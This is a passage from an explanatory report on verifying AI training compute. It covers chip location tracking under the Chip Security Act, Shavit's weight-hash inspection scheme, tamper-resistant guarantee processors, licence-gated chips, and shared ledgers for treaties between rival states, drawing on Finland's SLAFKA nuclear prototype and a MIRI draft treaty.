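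Companies would hold most of the records. The committee's version lets the Commerce Department keep a list of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip but does not require it to. Rehman argues that it should, partly because the list could later help verify a treaty. The list would come close to the chip register that the United States lacks, but would cover only exported chips.

The final version was still not public in early December 2026. Eastland, citing people familiar with the negotiations, reported that the bills cleared for the annual defence package had changed very little. She describes the act as requiring a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text uses similar words, allowing inventory monitoring could weaken the law considerably, since the CSET researchers rejected inventory software as insufficiently secure. NVIDIA might then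 be able to comply by using Fleet Intelligence with few changes.

### Is it feasible?

The act requires protection "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day it becomes law. So the argument over feasibility could determine whether the Commerce Department chooses signal delay or settles for certificates and occasional visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), relaying an interview with MIT Technology Review, reports that Representative Bill Foster said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions.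 Foster, a Democrat, co-sponsored the bill and plans another that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs.

Foster has an interest in the bill, and he said NVIDIA never put the statement in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm it. But his account fits NVIDIA's later actions. The company demonstrated a delay-based check in 2025 and now requires some customers to run software that such a check could be built on. The CAIS Action Fund also quotes NVIDIA as calling location software "technically feasible to develop" and says working prototypes exist for the H100.

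The trade associations' stronger argument is that the technology should be validated "at a global deployment scale" before the law requires it. A prototype on a few chips gives little evidence of how often a system would raise false alarms across millions of them, with firewalls, faulty networks and data centres that change their equipment every week. The CAIS Action Fund replies that the demand for worldwide validation is circular, because companies can't show that a system works worldwide until someone deploys it worldwide. The department could avoid this problem by starting with a few countries where it suspects smuggling and publishing the false alarm rate. The one-year limit leaves some time for that, but not much.

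### Backdoors and kill switches

China's government suspects that location checks could bring backdoors, which are hidden ways into a system, and kill switches, which let someone turn it off remotely. In the summer of 2025, its cyber regulator summoned NVIDIA over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a weaker chip that NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that US AI experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely, according to its announcement quoted in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), but it published no evidence with the claim. NVIDIA denies it and says its GPUs have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

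In a delay check, the chip signs a random number without reading anyone's data, and the server cannot switch the chip off. The CAIS Action Fund uses this to answer critics who compare the act with the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for US law enforcement to read people's messages. A location check reveals only the region a chip is in and whether it is working.

However, the group overstates the act's effect when it says that the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The sentence it quotes from the bill says that nothing in it may be construed as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop working outside a permitted area.) The Commerce Department therefore couldn't use the act to demand a kill switch, but a company could still add one, and Congress could require one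 in another law, so the sentence is unlikely to reassure a Chinese buyer.

Buyers elsewhere may also object. John Villasenor, a professor of engineering and law, told Marketplace's *Why would the US location track AI chips* (2025) that many potential purchasers would rightly be uncomfortable with the surveillance. He also expected that making good American AI harder to get would increase the incentive in China to invest locally. Supporters argue that exporters would be worse off without location checks, because a government that can't tell where chips go is more likely to block sales to whole regions. The November 2026 rule requiring a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries supports this argument.

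A buyer worried about secrecy has more reason to object to Fleet Intelligence than to a simple location check, because its agent collects data on power use and utilisation, which can reveal when a company is training a model. A location system designed for export controls could leave out this data. The buyer would still have to trust that NVIDIA's firmware does only what NVIDIA says, since publishing the agent's code does not let anyone inspect the firmware.

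### Where a chip is and what it computes

Even a perfect location system would have limited use for tracking training runs, because a chip's location doesn't show what it computes. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that might be serving an American firm's cloud customers or training a model for a middleman linked to China. The signed answers would be the same in both cases. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify.

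NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended the company's sales to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation. According to Tom's Hardware, he said that NVIDIA had studied all of Megaspeed's deployments of its GPUs "and counted every one". Even a correct count would not show whether customers in China had used the chips remotely, as alleged.

The Chip Security Act covers only exported chips, so it would also not help detect training inside the United States, where much of the world's frontier training takes place. For chips abroad, a government could use the location checks to count the chips in one area and estimate the largest training run they could perform. It could not tell from the checks whether the chips were in one building or several, or whether they were working together.

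## Chips that record their work or need a licence to run

To find out what a group of chips has computed, an auditor needs a record of their work. An H100 can attest to the software it has loaded, but only if its owner uses that feature. Several researchers have proposed in-chip controls that an owner couldn't simply leave off. These are functions in a chip or its firmware that record the chip's work, prove something about it or stop it.

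In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, set out a detailed scheme for keeping a record of chips' work. (Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind.) The scheme is meant to let governments check that nobody has broken an agreed rule on training runs, such as a limit on FLOP, without seeing the developer's data or model.

### Hashes of half-trained models

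A large model doesn't fit in one chip's memory, so developers split its parameters, or weights, among many chips. Training changes the weights after every batch. A copy of one chip's share of the weights therefore records one point in a particular run, and another run is unlikely to produce the same numbers.

In Shavit's scheme, each chip's firmware interrupts the work at random moments, about once every ten days in his example, and copies the weights to the developer's own storage. The moments have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each copy. The firmware also computes a hash of the copy, which it either keeps in memory that only it can write to or signs and sends to a server that the inspectors trust.

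Inspectors regularly pick some of the developer's chips from a register. They visit the data centre, or the developer sends the chips to a neutral site after removing any storage that holds secrets. The inspectors check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. For each hash, the developer must produce a training transcript, which contains the run's settings, its data in the order the chips used them, and copies of the model saved during the run. If the transcript is genuine, repeating the training it describes should produce the weights that the chip hashed.

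A working version would expose each way of cheating in the earlier example, where a developer put four entries about a run on a blockchain. If the developer hashed one data set and trained on another, the transcript would not lead to the logged weights. A compute figure that was a quarter too low would not match the number of training steps. An unrecorded second run would leave hashes on the chips that the developer couldn't explain.

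### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is:

s = (m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × m))

Inspectors check s chips every m days and want a chance p of detection. The run lasts T days, H is the FLOP limit, a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day, and the developer owns C chips. The smallest share of those chips that could have performed H FLOP in T days is H / (a × T × C). The term in brackets is the chance that a chip has logged at least one hash in m days if it logs f a day on average. The product of this chance and that share is q, the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds evidence.

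Suppose the limit is 10^26 FLOP, and a developer with 100,000 H100s exceeds it by another 10^26 FLOP over 90 days. The extra training needs at least about 12,900 chips running at full speed, or 12.9% of the total. If each chip logs a hash every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of logging one within a month, so q, the chance that a randomly inspected chip holds a recent hash from the run, is 12.2%. Inspecting six chips a month gives a 90% chance of catching the run within the 90 days.

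The formula covers only the work beyond the limit, because an earlier hash doesn't prove a violation if the developer could have stopped training there. Shavit therefore claims only to catch runs that reach twice the limit. A regulator could compensate by setting the limit, H, at half the size of the runs it wants to catch.

Shavit calculates that using fewer chips for longer reduces a developer's chance of detection by less than 5%. Each month's sample is less likely to include one of the chips used in the run, but the run lasts through more inspections. Spreading the run over more chips doesn't help the developer avoid detection either.

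Finding a small run among all the world's chips takes far more work. Shavit estimates that detecting a run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere on earth would take 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would require 232 people, slightly fewer than the 280 inspectors who worked for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 2021. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, which together have twice the computing power of the stock that Epoch AI counted in January 2026. With Epoch AI's count and a run of 10^26 FLOP, his formula gives about 11,500 inspections a year, enough work for about a dozen people.

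Logging slows training. In a run on 32,000 chips, one chip or another would stop to log a hash every 27 seconds on average. Chips in a large run work in step, so the rest may have to wait. If each stop lasted a second, the run would lose almost 4% of its time. Logging a tenth as often would cut the loss to 0.4%, but inspectors in the example above would then have to check 23 chips a month instead of six.

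### Re-running part of a run

Inspectors still have to test whether a transcript is genuine, and repeating a frontier run would cost as much as the original. Shavit borrows a cheaper method from proof of learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021 to help developers prove they had trained a model when someone else claimed it. The checker picks pairs of consecutive saved copies of the model, loads the earlier one, trains it on the data listed for the steps between them, and compares the result with the later one.

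Suppose a developer saves its model every hour for 90 days, which makes 2,160 copies. Inspectors who re-run 22 randomly chosen hours repeat about 1% of the computation. If the developer gave false data for a tenth of the hours, the inspectors have a 90% chance of picking at least one of them. If it gave false data for a single hour, their chance is 1%. Saving so often also takes a lot of storage. At 800 gigabytes each, the copies would take up 1.7 petabytes (1,700 terabytes).

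Inspectors can check the run without ever seeing the transcript. The developer first gives them only the transcript's hashes, then loads the real files into a neutral cluster that both sides trust. The cluster has no outside connection and no permanent storage. It confirms that the files match the hashes, re-runs the chosen hours, checks whether the run obeyed the rules, and reports only a pass or a fail. Someone has to build and guard the cluster, and each type of chip may need its own. Shavit expects maintenance to be difficult.

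### Runs that don't repeat exactly

Chips add rounded numbers in a varying order, so even an honest re-run drifts from the original weights. The inspectors therefore have to accept weights that only approximately match, which leaves a dishonest developer some room to hide a difference.

In September 2025 researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, put the same question 1,000 times to a language model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, even though the model was set to choose its most likely next word every time. The main cause was that the server grouped requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order in which numbers were added. After the researchers rewrote the software, all 1,000 answers were identical, though a separate speed test with a smaller model took about 60% longer than usual. The result suggests that engineers can make computations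 exactly repeatable at some loss of speed. But the experiment only ran a finished model, and training on thousands of chips has more sources of variation, so it doesn't show how much a frontier training run would slow down.

Even if training could be repeated exactly, a developer could still cheat by inventing a transcript that leads to the right weights. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original proof of learning. Shavit's version has to withstand a stronger opponent, since the developer knows the true transcript and may be willing to use more computing to fake one than it used for the training run. He leaves a provably secure method as an open problem.

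He does suggest ways to make faking harder. The developer could have its chips log a hash of the data and settings before training starts, when it can't yet know which weights the chips will hold at random moments months later. That would stop it from inventing data and settings afterwards to explain those weights. Inspectors could also require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short number, so that a developer can't pass off one long run as several short ones. They could keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does. Logging the data in advance doesn't suit reinforcement learning, though, because the model's own attempts become the training data and don't exist beforehand. Developers now rely on this kind of training much more than they did in 2023.

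*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a test for "proof of training data" that takes less computation. A model does unusually well on text it has just trained on, and the advantage fades as training continues. A checker can therefore measure each saved copy's error on the batches that supposedly came just before it. If the copy shows no advantage, the developer probably didn't use those batches. (Covenant-72B's scoring system used a similar comparison to catch copied updates.) The test requires only running the model, but it can't examine text that the developer left out of the transcript, so inspectors still have to re-run parts of the training to find extra data.

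### Telling training from other work

Shavit's firmware must also detect when to log. AI chips run climate models and other simulations, and he found no straightforward way to tell these from training. The firmware would then have to find the weights, which different programs keep in different parts of memory. Until researchers solve these problems, he would exempt some chips, so inspectors could confirm only that no forbidden run took place on the chips the developer let them monitor.

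Software can classify workloads fairly well when customers don't disguise their work. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, classifiers that use data such as power draw, network traffic and memory use have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Accuracy drops when a customer splits training among several providers, and as of April 2026 nobody had systematically tested the classifiers on customers who do disguise their work.

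Even a classifier that is 95% accurate can produce many false alarms. If a cloud company runs 10,000 jobs, 100 of which are AI training, and the classifier mislabels 5% of each kind, it will correctly flag 95 training jobs and wrongly flag 495 others. About five in six alarms would then be false. A regulator could use the classifier to decide which customers to question, but not as proof of AI training.

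*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a different approach that doesn't require trusting the AI chips. A device outside the cluster would copy the light in the cluster's optical cables, then hash and timestamp all the data going in and out. Inspectors could later ask for the data behind some of the hashes, chosen at random by a coin-flip protocol that neither side controls. If re-running the samples showed that the declared work used nearly all of the cluster's capacity, little would be left for a hidden training run.

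The proposal is conceptual, though its components are established or use commercial hardware. The developer would have to store the data its cluster sends out or be able to recreate it. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs answering users at 200 million tokens a second would send out about 40 gigabytes a second, or 3.5 petabytes a day.

### A guard beside every chip

Shavit's inspectors learn of a forbidden run after it has happened. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could also prevent one. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, much simpler chip, the "guarantee processor". All data and instructions going to or from the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could check and encrypt them and sign statements about them.

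The guarantee processors could combine their records so that a developer could prove it trained a model with fewer than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact number. For example, each chip could attach a signed running total to the weights whenever they leave it, and the next chip would add its own work to the total.

If sensors in the enclosure detected an attempt to open it, the system would wipe the chip's secrets, including the private key. The owner could no longer sign false statements with that chip. The system could optionally blow tiny fuses and destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

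The guarantees are "flexible" because the rules could change after the chip is sold. Depending on the design, the chip's owner, a government or a group of states acting by agreement could change them. A rule might require safety tests during any run above a certain size. Guarantee processors would have to install a firmware update regularly, perhaps every three months, and would block the chip if an update didn't arrive. Regulators could thus respond to the problems of fixed FLOP thresholds without waiting for new hardware.

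Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware can't detect a user's intent. A model does the same computation to find weaknesses in a computer system whether its user plans to fix them or exploit them. They also expect the method to work only for the largest runs, because some people will always have access to chips without guarantee processors.

### What exists so far

Some of the parts exist. NVIDIA's recent chips can attest to the software they run and encrypt their work. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that this protection did not yet extend to jobs that use several GPUs together, though NVIDIA had suggested that its next generation would support them. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), trusted hardware could govern small models but not yet frontier-scale ones. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a chip's security component, and according to Shavit,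 NVIDIA, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to build Caliptra into their products.

The H100 also has counters for the FLOP it performs, its data traffic and its power use. A regulator could use them quite soon to measure a cooperative company's training runs. But the counters are meant for debugging and are accessible through the firmware, so *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates them as the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. It also cites an assessment that no working prototype of a tamper-resistant counter exists.

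NVIDIA has restricted what legitimate owners can do with its chips at least once. In 2021 it used firmware to limit cryptocurrency mining on a gaming graphics card, so that miners would not buy up the supply. The limit stopped working after NVIDIA released a driver that lifted it, and the company had to bring it back. A government trying to hide a training run would have far more money and patience than the miners, who wanted only a modest profit.

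Full guarantee processors will take years, so Petrie and colleagues suggest starting with cruder versions. A server's network card, which already handles traffic with other servers, could act as the guarantee processor for all the server's chips, with locks, seals and cameras in place of an enclosure. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also considers adding hardware to existing chips or changing only the firmware.

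Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls and companies' fear of theft to create demand for these early versions. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required some data centres abroad to install strict protection for model weights from 2026, but BIS repealed most of the rule, which removed much of that pressure. The Chip Security Act could restore some of it, but only for location checks, and companies might comply without new hardware.

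### Chips that need a licence

A chip can also be designed to need a licence before it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie that puts about 10,000 small security blocks on a chip, each controlling part of its essential circuits. Together the blocks would use less than 1% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Each block holds an allowance that goes down as the chip works. When the allowance runs low, the chip generates a random number, and the licensing authority signs it with a private key. The blocks check the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer built permanently into the chip, and top up the allowance. Because the number is new each time, an owner can't reuse an old licence.

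An allowance of 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 12 days at full speed, or 29 days at 40% of full speed. The authority would then know the maximum each chip could have computed, but not whether the work was training.

Representative Bill Foster wants to write a version of licensing into US law. Reuters reported that he had earlier planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from starting up without a licence under export controls. According to Infobae, the Chip Security Act includes only the tracking, so it would give officials no way to disable a diverted chip if they found one. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced GPU to verify a licence before connecting.

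Foster has not published a text, and the rule's effect would depend heavily on its details. If "connect" means joining a network, an isolated data centre might escape the rule. If a chip checks its licence only once, a buyer could obtain the licence honestly in Singapore and then ship the licensed chip to China. To prevent this, officials would need licences that expire and a location check at each renewal.

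Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed a different kind of licence in his essay *d/acc: one year later* (January 2025). He wanted the world to be able to cut its available AI computing by 90% to 99% for a year or two if a dangerous AI seemed close. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would contain a security chip that needed weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The same signatures would work on every chip, so the three bodies could not keep one country's chips running while stopping another's.

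| | Foster's planned bill | Buterin's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | Presumably the US government | Three international bodies, all of which must sign |
| What permission covers | One chip | Every industrial AI chip |
| When the chip checks | Before it connects | Every week |
| Main purpose | Stopping smuggled chips | Pausing AI development worldwide |
| Record that results | Potentially a list of licensed chips | A list of weekly signatures |

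Buterin suggested that a chip could also require a cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain. This would prevent the three bodies from publicly refusing to sign while secretly sending signatures to a few favoured data centres, because any signature that worked for one chip would be public and every other owner could copy it. The signatures and proof would be short, so an isolated data centre could bring them in on a memory stick without sending out any information about its work.

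This is a better use for a blockchain than most of those in the earlier sections, because the hardware would enforce publication. Chrome does the same for web certificates by rejecting unlogged ones. A signed log with witnesses could also work, as long as the witnesses didn't collude to show a few chips a different version.

But Buterin's ledger would gain only one set of signatures a week and wouldn't record who was training what. To make it a record of training runs, the designers would have to change what needs permission. For example, a chip could run freely in small groups but need a published licence to join a group large enough for a frontier run. Petrie and colleagues discuss limits on cluster size and licences for computations above a threshold. If the limit held, nobody could start a large run on these chips without leaving an entry in the ledger. No ledger or reporting law can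 ensure that. The entry could still name a shell company or misdescribe the run.

### Who could turn the chips off

Opponents fear controls that can stop a data centre more than controls that only keep records. Tom's Hardware reported in August 2025 that NVIDIA had called kill switches permanent flaws and a gift to hackers. This objection is strongest against a secret command that disables a chip remotely. A licence needs no such command, because the chip stops when its permission runs out, on a date its owner would know. But an attacker who disrupted the licensing authority for long enough could stop every chip that depended on it. If the world's 15 million H100-equivalents all stopped for a week, the lost computing would be worth about $5 billion at $2 an hour per H100, not counting the harm to hospitals, banks and others that rely on it.

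The authority could also abuse its power. A government that licenses individual chips could refuse to renew licences during a trade dispute, or threaten to. Buterin's design makes this less tempting, because a government that persuaded one of the bodies not to sign would stop its own chips too. The protection is weaker if that government has many older chips, or chips from a manufacturer outside the scheme. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring several major states to approve any rule, and also discuss workloads that no later rule could forbid.

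If all three bodies must sign, none can abuse the system by authorising the chips alone, but any one can abuse it by refusing to sign, which stops them all. Suppose each body independently fails to sign in 1% of weeks, whether through a fault or a political quarrel. The chips would then lack permission in about 3% of weeks, or between one and two weeks a year. If any three of five bodies were enough, this would happen in about 0.001% of weeks, but two bodies that wanted a pause could no longer impose one. Longer-lasting signatures would cover brief faults but make a pause take effect more slowly.

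Petrie and colleagues respond to fears of coercion by pointing out that guarantee processors can verify compliance with rules without enforcing them, which they say would give states no new coercive power. That is true only if the chips keep running without updates. If updates are compulsory, whoever signs the firmware can shut the chips down by withholding them, even if the rules don't provide for it.

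Any of these controls may have security flaws that let an attacker forge records or keep a chip running without permission. Shavit assumes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so he relies on inspectors finding the damage afterwards. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also recommends making tampering detectable, as in nuclear inspections, because perfect protection is unrealistic. Detecting tampering afterwards works better for work records than for licence checks. Inspectors can discover a falsified log months later and still punish the developer, but by the time they find a disabled licence check, the forbidden run may be over.

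Foreign buyers would weigh all this against chips from other suppliers. Transformer describes the worry that even compulsory tracking could drive them away from American technology. The possibility of a shutdown would give them a stronger reason to leave. Tom's Hardware adds that other countries could demand controls of their own, which would split the market further. Shavit hopes for the opposite effect, arguing that the United States might be able to sell Chinese companies chips it now withholds if they could prove what they used their chips for.

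### Old chips

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, which would then take another four years to spread widely enough. If the firms started in January 2027, the metering would be widespread enough between mid-2032 and early 2035. The paper warns that chip manufacturing may be less concentrated by then, in which case a few governments could no longer impose the controls on most of the world's new chips.

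If the world's AI computing power doubled every year, chips sold before the change would supply only a sixteenth of it four years later. At the failure rates that regulators have considered, though, most of those chips would still work, and the 15 million H100-equivalents that existed in January 2026 would be enough for more than 460 simultaneous runs of 10^26 FLOP. Shavit concedes that unmonitored chips put a lower limit on the size of run that his system can reliably detect. Firmware updates could add some form of logging to newer chips already in use, but a smuggler would have no reason to install them.

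## Keeping records between states that do not trust each other

Most of the measures described so far depend on a government that can enforce them. The United States can fine a company that hides a training run, or refuse to license its next delivery of chips. It can't make the Chinese government open its data centres, and it would have little reason to trust a list of them drawn up by Beijing alone. Chinese officials would be no more willing to rely on a chip register kept by BIS. The case for a shared ledger is strongest here, because neither government would accept the other's database.

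### A copy in each capital

Nuclear arms control has the same difficulty. *The trust machine* (Burford, 2020), a report for King's College London, proposes that each country in a disarmament process run one or more nodes of a permissioned blockchain. The entries might include stockpile declarations, nuclear fuel measurements, and inspection reports signed by several parties. If one government altered its copy, the hashes would no longer match those in the other countries' copies. Rival governments are also unlikely to collude to rewrite the ledger, which is the main danger when a few companies run one. Two rivals might still both want to hide something from other countries, so it would be sensible to give a neutral body a copy too.

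Burford's most useful idea for AI is an "escrow" for national declarations. A government enters an encrypted declaration now and reveals parts of it later, as relations improve. Suppose China and the United States each list their large data centres and the number of chips in each. Each government adds a random value to every line so that nobody can guess its contents from the hash, then hashes the lines and combines the hashes in a tree like the one used for web certificates. It gives the other only the root hash, which reveals nothing about the sites.

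Two years later, US intelligence finds a large data centre in western China and asks China whether it was on the list. If the list has 1,000 sites, China can answer by sending the site's line, its random value and ten hashes. The Americans check these against the root, and the other 999 lines stay secret. If China can't produce the line, the Americans have good evidence that it left the site out.

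If a government left a tenth of its sites off its list and its rival found 22 of its sites at random, there would be a 90% chance that at least one of the 22 was missing from the list. The real chance would be lower, because a government would omit the sites that are hardest to find. The rival would also have to reveal that it knew about a site in order to ask about it, which intelligence agencies are often reluctant to do.

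Two governments could do all this without a blockchain. Each could give the other a signed note containing the root's 64 characters, and neither could later deny having signed. A shared ledger becomes more useful when dozens of countries need to see thousands of entries in the same order. A signed log with the governments as witnesses would also work, if they could agree on who should run it.

Burford goes too far in writing that a shared ledger gives its members very high confidence in the "veracity" of the data, because a node in Beijing can't be used to check what happens inside a data centre in Texas. He does describe his report as conceptual, and it leaves aside the political and technical difficulties of cooperation.

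### Finland's nuclear accounts

The closest thing to a test of this idea is SLAFKA, a prototype that the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington, built with Finland's nuclear regulator, STUK, and the University of New South Wales. Finland has to account for its nuclear material to both the IAEA and, under the Euratom treaty, the European Commission. It also plans to bury spent fuel more than 400 metres underground, where inspectors will no longer be able to examine it and will have to depend on the records. The burial site is meant to operate for about 100 years.

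STUK already had a central database called SAFKA. But STUK, the Commission and the IAEA each kept their own accounts and did not compare the balances, so an error could go unnoticed for a long time. The IAEA might learn of a change only 30 to 60 days after it happened.

SLAFKA, short for "shared ledger SAFKA", put the accounts on a single ledger that ran on Hyperledger Fabric, the software that Bore and colleagues had used for malaria simulations. Each entry covered a numbered batch of nuclear material and could give its owner, location, form, and the weight of each element in it. When a company shipped a batch, it named the recipient, and the ledger showed the batch as in transit until the recipient confirmed it had arrived. The recipient couldn't change the weight when confirming. If its own measurement differed, it had to make a separate entry, so both figures stayed on the record.

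Every batch also had a mark showing whether a regulator had verified it. Any new transaction by the holder removed the mark, and only a regulator could restore it. A chip register could copy this feature to show which entries an inspector had confirmed and which only the owner had reported. A chip would lose its mark automatically when it changed hands.

The ledger's six members were fictional stand-ins for two power companies, the operator of the underground store, and the Finnish, European and international regulators. According to the Stimson Center's *Launching SLAFKA*, a company could see only the material it held or was about to receive, while the regulators could see every transaction. The system hid a batch's exact position inside a facility from the international regulator but not from the other two. The project used no real accounts. Its aim, according to the Stimson Center's *Safeguards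 Program Attends SLAFKA project kick-off* (2019), was to introduce the operators and STUK to the technology without compromising real data.

The partners demonstrated SLAFKA in Helsinki on 10 March 2020. It could record the usual transactions, match shipments with receipts automatically, and produce reports in formats the industry already used. Regulators using such a system could see changes as companies entered them, without waiting weeks for a report.

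SLAFKA's developers did not test what would happen if the members distrusted one another. Only the node that proposed an entry confirmed that it was valid, so a member could in theory have approved its own invalid entries. The developers had not decided who would have to approve which entries, and called this a significant gap. They also used rules in the program to hide each company's data, and left Fabric's stronger privacy features for later. Since members that share a Fabric ledger hold full copies of it, a member that got around those rules could probably have read its competitors' accounts.

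The companies were also all in one country. Every batch had to have an owner and foreign buyers were not members, so when a company exported a batch, the system recorded the Finnish regulator as its new owner. A ledger between rival states would consist largely of cross-border transfers like these.

SLAFKA's developers acknowledged that a blockchain does not correct bad data entered into it, and that inspectors would have to keep visiting. Nuclear accounts are easier to check than training records because inspectors can weigh or measure most nuclear material again. They can also check a chip register by counting the chips. A site that starts the year with 32,000 chips, receives 4,000, ships 1,000 and reports 144 failures should end with 34,856. But a finished computation leaves nothing to weigh or count, so inspectors would depend on logs made during the run.

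Finland does not appear to have put SLAFKA into use. The country reports through Euratom, so the whole region would have to adopt any such ledger, and the pandemic made it hard for the team to show the prototype to Euratom officials. According to the Stimson Center, participants at a workshop before the launch concluded that politics at the IAEA would probably hinder the technology's use, and 76% of them thought state authorities should lead investment in it.

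Cindy Vestergaard, who had worked on SLAFKA at the Stimson Center, still called it a prototype in a later article for NEI Magazine. By then she worked for DataTrails, a company that had run a similar trial with low-level waste at Sellafield, a British nuclear site. She wrote that the two trials had shown such ledgers can eliminate errors and significantly reduce costs, but gave no figures for either. The IAEA held an event on "exploratory cooperation" on ledgers in January 2025, which suggests that the work was still at an early stage. The European Commission (2025) replaced the reporting rules that SLAFKA had followed, effective July 2025.

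### A treaty that relies on each side's own evidence

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty that would have required monitoring of Covenant-72B. They want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task until people know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. The researchers estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

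*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The ban would apply to runs well below the frontier. By the draft's figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model, took about 5 × 10^24. People could keep using existing models.

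Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. A single group of 16 H100s running at 40% of peak speed would need almost five years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP, so it could not realistically break the ban on runs that large. But it could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, which is supposed to require approval, in 18 days.

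A hundred such groups, connected over the internet as in the Covenant-72B run, could perform 10^24 FLOP in the same 18 days. Allowing for the losses that Epoch AI's figures suggest, the run might take about six weeks. The 1,600 chips would cost around $50 million. No single site would break the 16-chip rule, so to detect the run the coalition would have to notice the purchases or the traffic between the sites.

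The coalition would track all new AI chips and try to find existing ones. Intelligence and law enforcement agencies would combine chip sales records, company declarations, electricity use data, whistleblower tips, and inspections of suspicious sites. Inspectors at monitored facilities would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, mainly to tell whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. In-chip controls could replace some of this work once the coalition had developed tamper-resistant versions.

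To deal with distrust, the main text of the draft supports separate American and Chinese efforts to check that everyone complies. It does not call for a blockchain or any other shared ledger, which would give each government a copy of the same record. Having each government gather its own evidence would cost much more, but it could reveal undeclared chips. The MIRI researchers reject voluntary registration because they expect that the American and Chinese governments would each assume the other was hiding chips.

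A ledger could still hold what each government declares, along with inspection reports signed by both the inspectors and their hosts. Each side would compare the entries with its own evidence. The first declaration might be awkward for China, because an honest list would include smuggled chips, and their serial numbers could help American prosecutors find the companies that diverted them. Negotiators would probably have to offer an amnesty, or let China declare the chips without serial numbers, which would make the declaration harder to check.

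Compute limits weaken as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10^22 FLOP could match today's run of 10^24 in a little over four years, and the ban would then need to start at what is now the monitoring threshold. The MIRI researchers therefore want to restrict research on better training methods as well, and to check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They argue this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But people can write down or remember an algorithm, so these restrictions would be much harder to verify than a count of chips.

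The MIRI researchers acknowledge other weaknesses. Verification could leak secrets, and governments could misuse the power to monitor researchers. A state could run a secret project or stay outside the agreement altogether. The draft also leaves existing chips in place, so a member that expelled the inspectors could start training quickly. Destroying the chips would give other countries far more time to respond, but the researchers chose to keep them so that people could keep using current AI. They think the plan would work technically if governments adopted it now, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. An appendix sets out a slower route that begins with measures to build confidence and transparency.

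### What rivals could check without seeing secrets

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* considers the technical side of the problem without proposing a treaty. The board is made up of independent scientists, and its brief does not represent the UN's position. Aaron Scher, one of the four researchers behind the draft treaty, took part in the expert discussion that informed the brief, so it is not independent of MIRI's work. The brief lists what outsiders could check now or soon, including how much computing power a developer has, whether it is used to train or run models, where the chips are, and what data went into training. It leaves out a model's inner workings, because even the developer can't reliably interpret them.

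The scientists describe several ways to check such facts while keeping the rest secret:

| Method | What the other side learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Protected computing in recent chips | The result of a program that both sides have reviewed | Probably not secure against every state |
| Meters added to existing chips | Power use and data traffic over time | Can't show what the chips are computing |
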